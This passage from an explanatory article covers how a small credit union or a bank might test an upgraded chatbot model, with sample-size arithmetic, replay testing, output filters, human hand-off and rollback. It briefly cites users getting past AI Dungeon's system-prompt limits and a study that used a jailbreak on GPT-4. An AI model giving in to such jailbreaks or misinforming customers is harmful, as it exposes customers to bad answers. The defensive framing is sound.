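At the two-sided 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

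n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

If the old version makes errors in 0.1% of conversations and the new one in 0.2%, detecting the difference requires about 23,500 conversations per version, or 47,000 in total. In a test of that size, the old version would make about 24 errors and the new one about 47.

The credit union would need 94 days to collect them, even if half its customers got the new model from the first day. Giving the new model to a smaller share of customers is safer for them but takes longer, because that group grows more slowly.

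| Share of customers with the new model | Time needed at 500 conversations a day | At 50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 11 months | 3 days |
| 1% | over 8 years | 1 month |

The bank handles 50,000 conversations a day, so it has time to be careful. The credit union may not have the 94 days it needs. In Anthropic's 60-day notice period it handles only 30,000 conversations, and with 15,000 for each version it would have about a 61% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate. OpenAI's six months' notice would be long enough, but the three months that GPT-4.1's customers got would be slightly too short.

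A small service should therefore measure rare faults by replaying stored messages, because it can use months of them at once. It may also need fewer messages if it sends the same ones to both versions. If the new model fails on every message that the old one failed on, and on as many others, about 7,850 messages are enough, or 16 days' worth. If the two versions fail on unrelated messages, it still needs the full 23,500.

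The live trial can then focus on common events. To detect a rise in transfers to clerks from 10% to 12%, the credit union needs about 3,840 conversations per version, which takes 15 days with traffic split evenly. Such a rise might be the first sign that the new model interprets an instruction differently.

### Limiting the harm from a bad answer

Some faults will get through all of this, so a deployer also has to limit what a bad answer can do. It can start by narrowing the subjects the service covers. An instruction in the system prompt is the simplest way, but it relies on the model that has just changed, and players of AI Dungeon easily got past the game's fantasy setting. Limits in ordinary software are more dependable. If the assistant's payment tool accepts only transfers between a customer's own accounts, no version of the model can send money to a stranger, though customers who want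 to pay someone else have to do it another way.

Approved answers also narrow the output. When a customer asks about fees, the model can choose from texts that staff have written, with the amount taken from the price database. It then can't invent a fee, but it can still choose the wrong text, and someone has to keep the texts correct. The chatbot that misinformed Air Canada's customer may have used a fixed script. Approved answers help little with unusual questions. If they cover 70% of questions, the credit union's clerks have to handle the other 150 conversations a day.

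An output filter checks each answer before the customer sees it and blocks those that look wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. At a fault rate of 0.2%, the credit union gets about ten faulty answers every ten days. The filter stops nine of them but also blocks about 50 good answers. More than eight of every ten blocked answers are good, because good answers are far more common. The deployer has to measure both rates again after an upgrade, since a new model may word its mistakes differently.

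In the 2023 comparison, Chen and colleagues used a popular jailbreak to ask GPT-4 questions that it was supposed to refuse. The share it answered fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, probably because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The refusals also became less useful, shrinking from a paragraph of reasons to a short apology. These figures come from an old model under deliberate attack, so they are weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes a bank's filter would miss.

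Another option is to send only risky questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could predict negative flips. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped. No signal was best for every task and every update. They used small open-weight models because several of the signals require internal data that developers of closed models do not provide. This option is also available only until the old model is retired.

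Transferring customers to a person works for problems that nobody foresaw, provided the assistant offers the transfer when it is needed. A button that customers can press at any time removes that condition. But every transfer takes staff time. If 10% of the credit union's conversations go to a clerk and each takes eight minutes, the clerk spends almost seven hours a day on them. If a new version transferred twice as many customers, the credit union would need a second clerk from the day it launched.

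The last safeguard is a rollback that staff have already practised. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. A deployer can be faster if it stores the old model's name together with the prompt, settings and filters that worked with it, and practises switching them all at once. Restoring only the model could pair it with a prompt rewritten for its successor, a combination nobody has tested. Once the provider retires the old model, the credit union can only switch to another model that is still available, so it should have one that has already passed the same tests.
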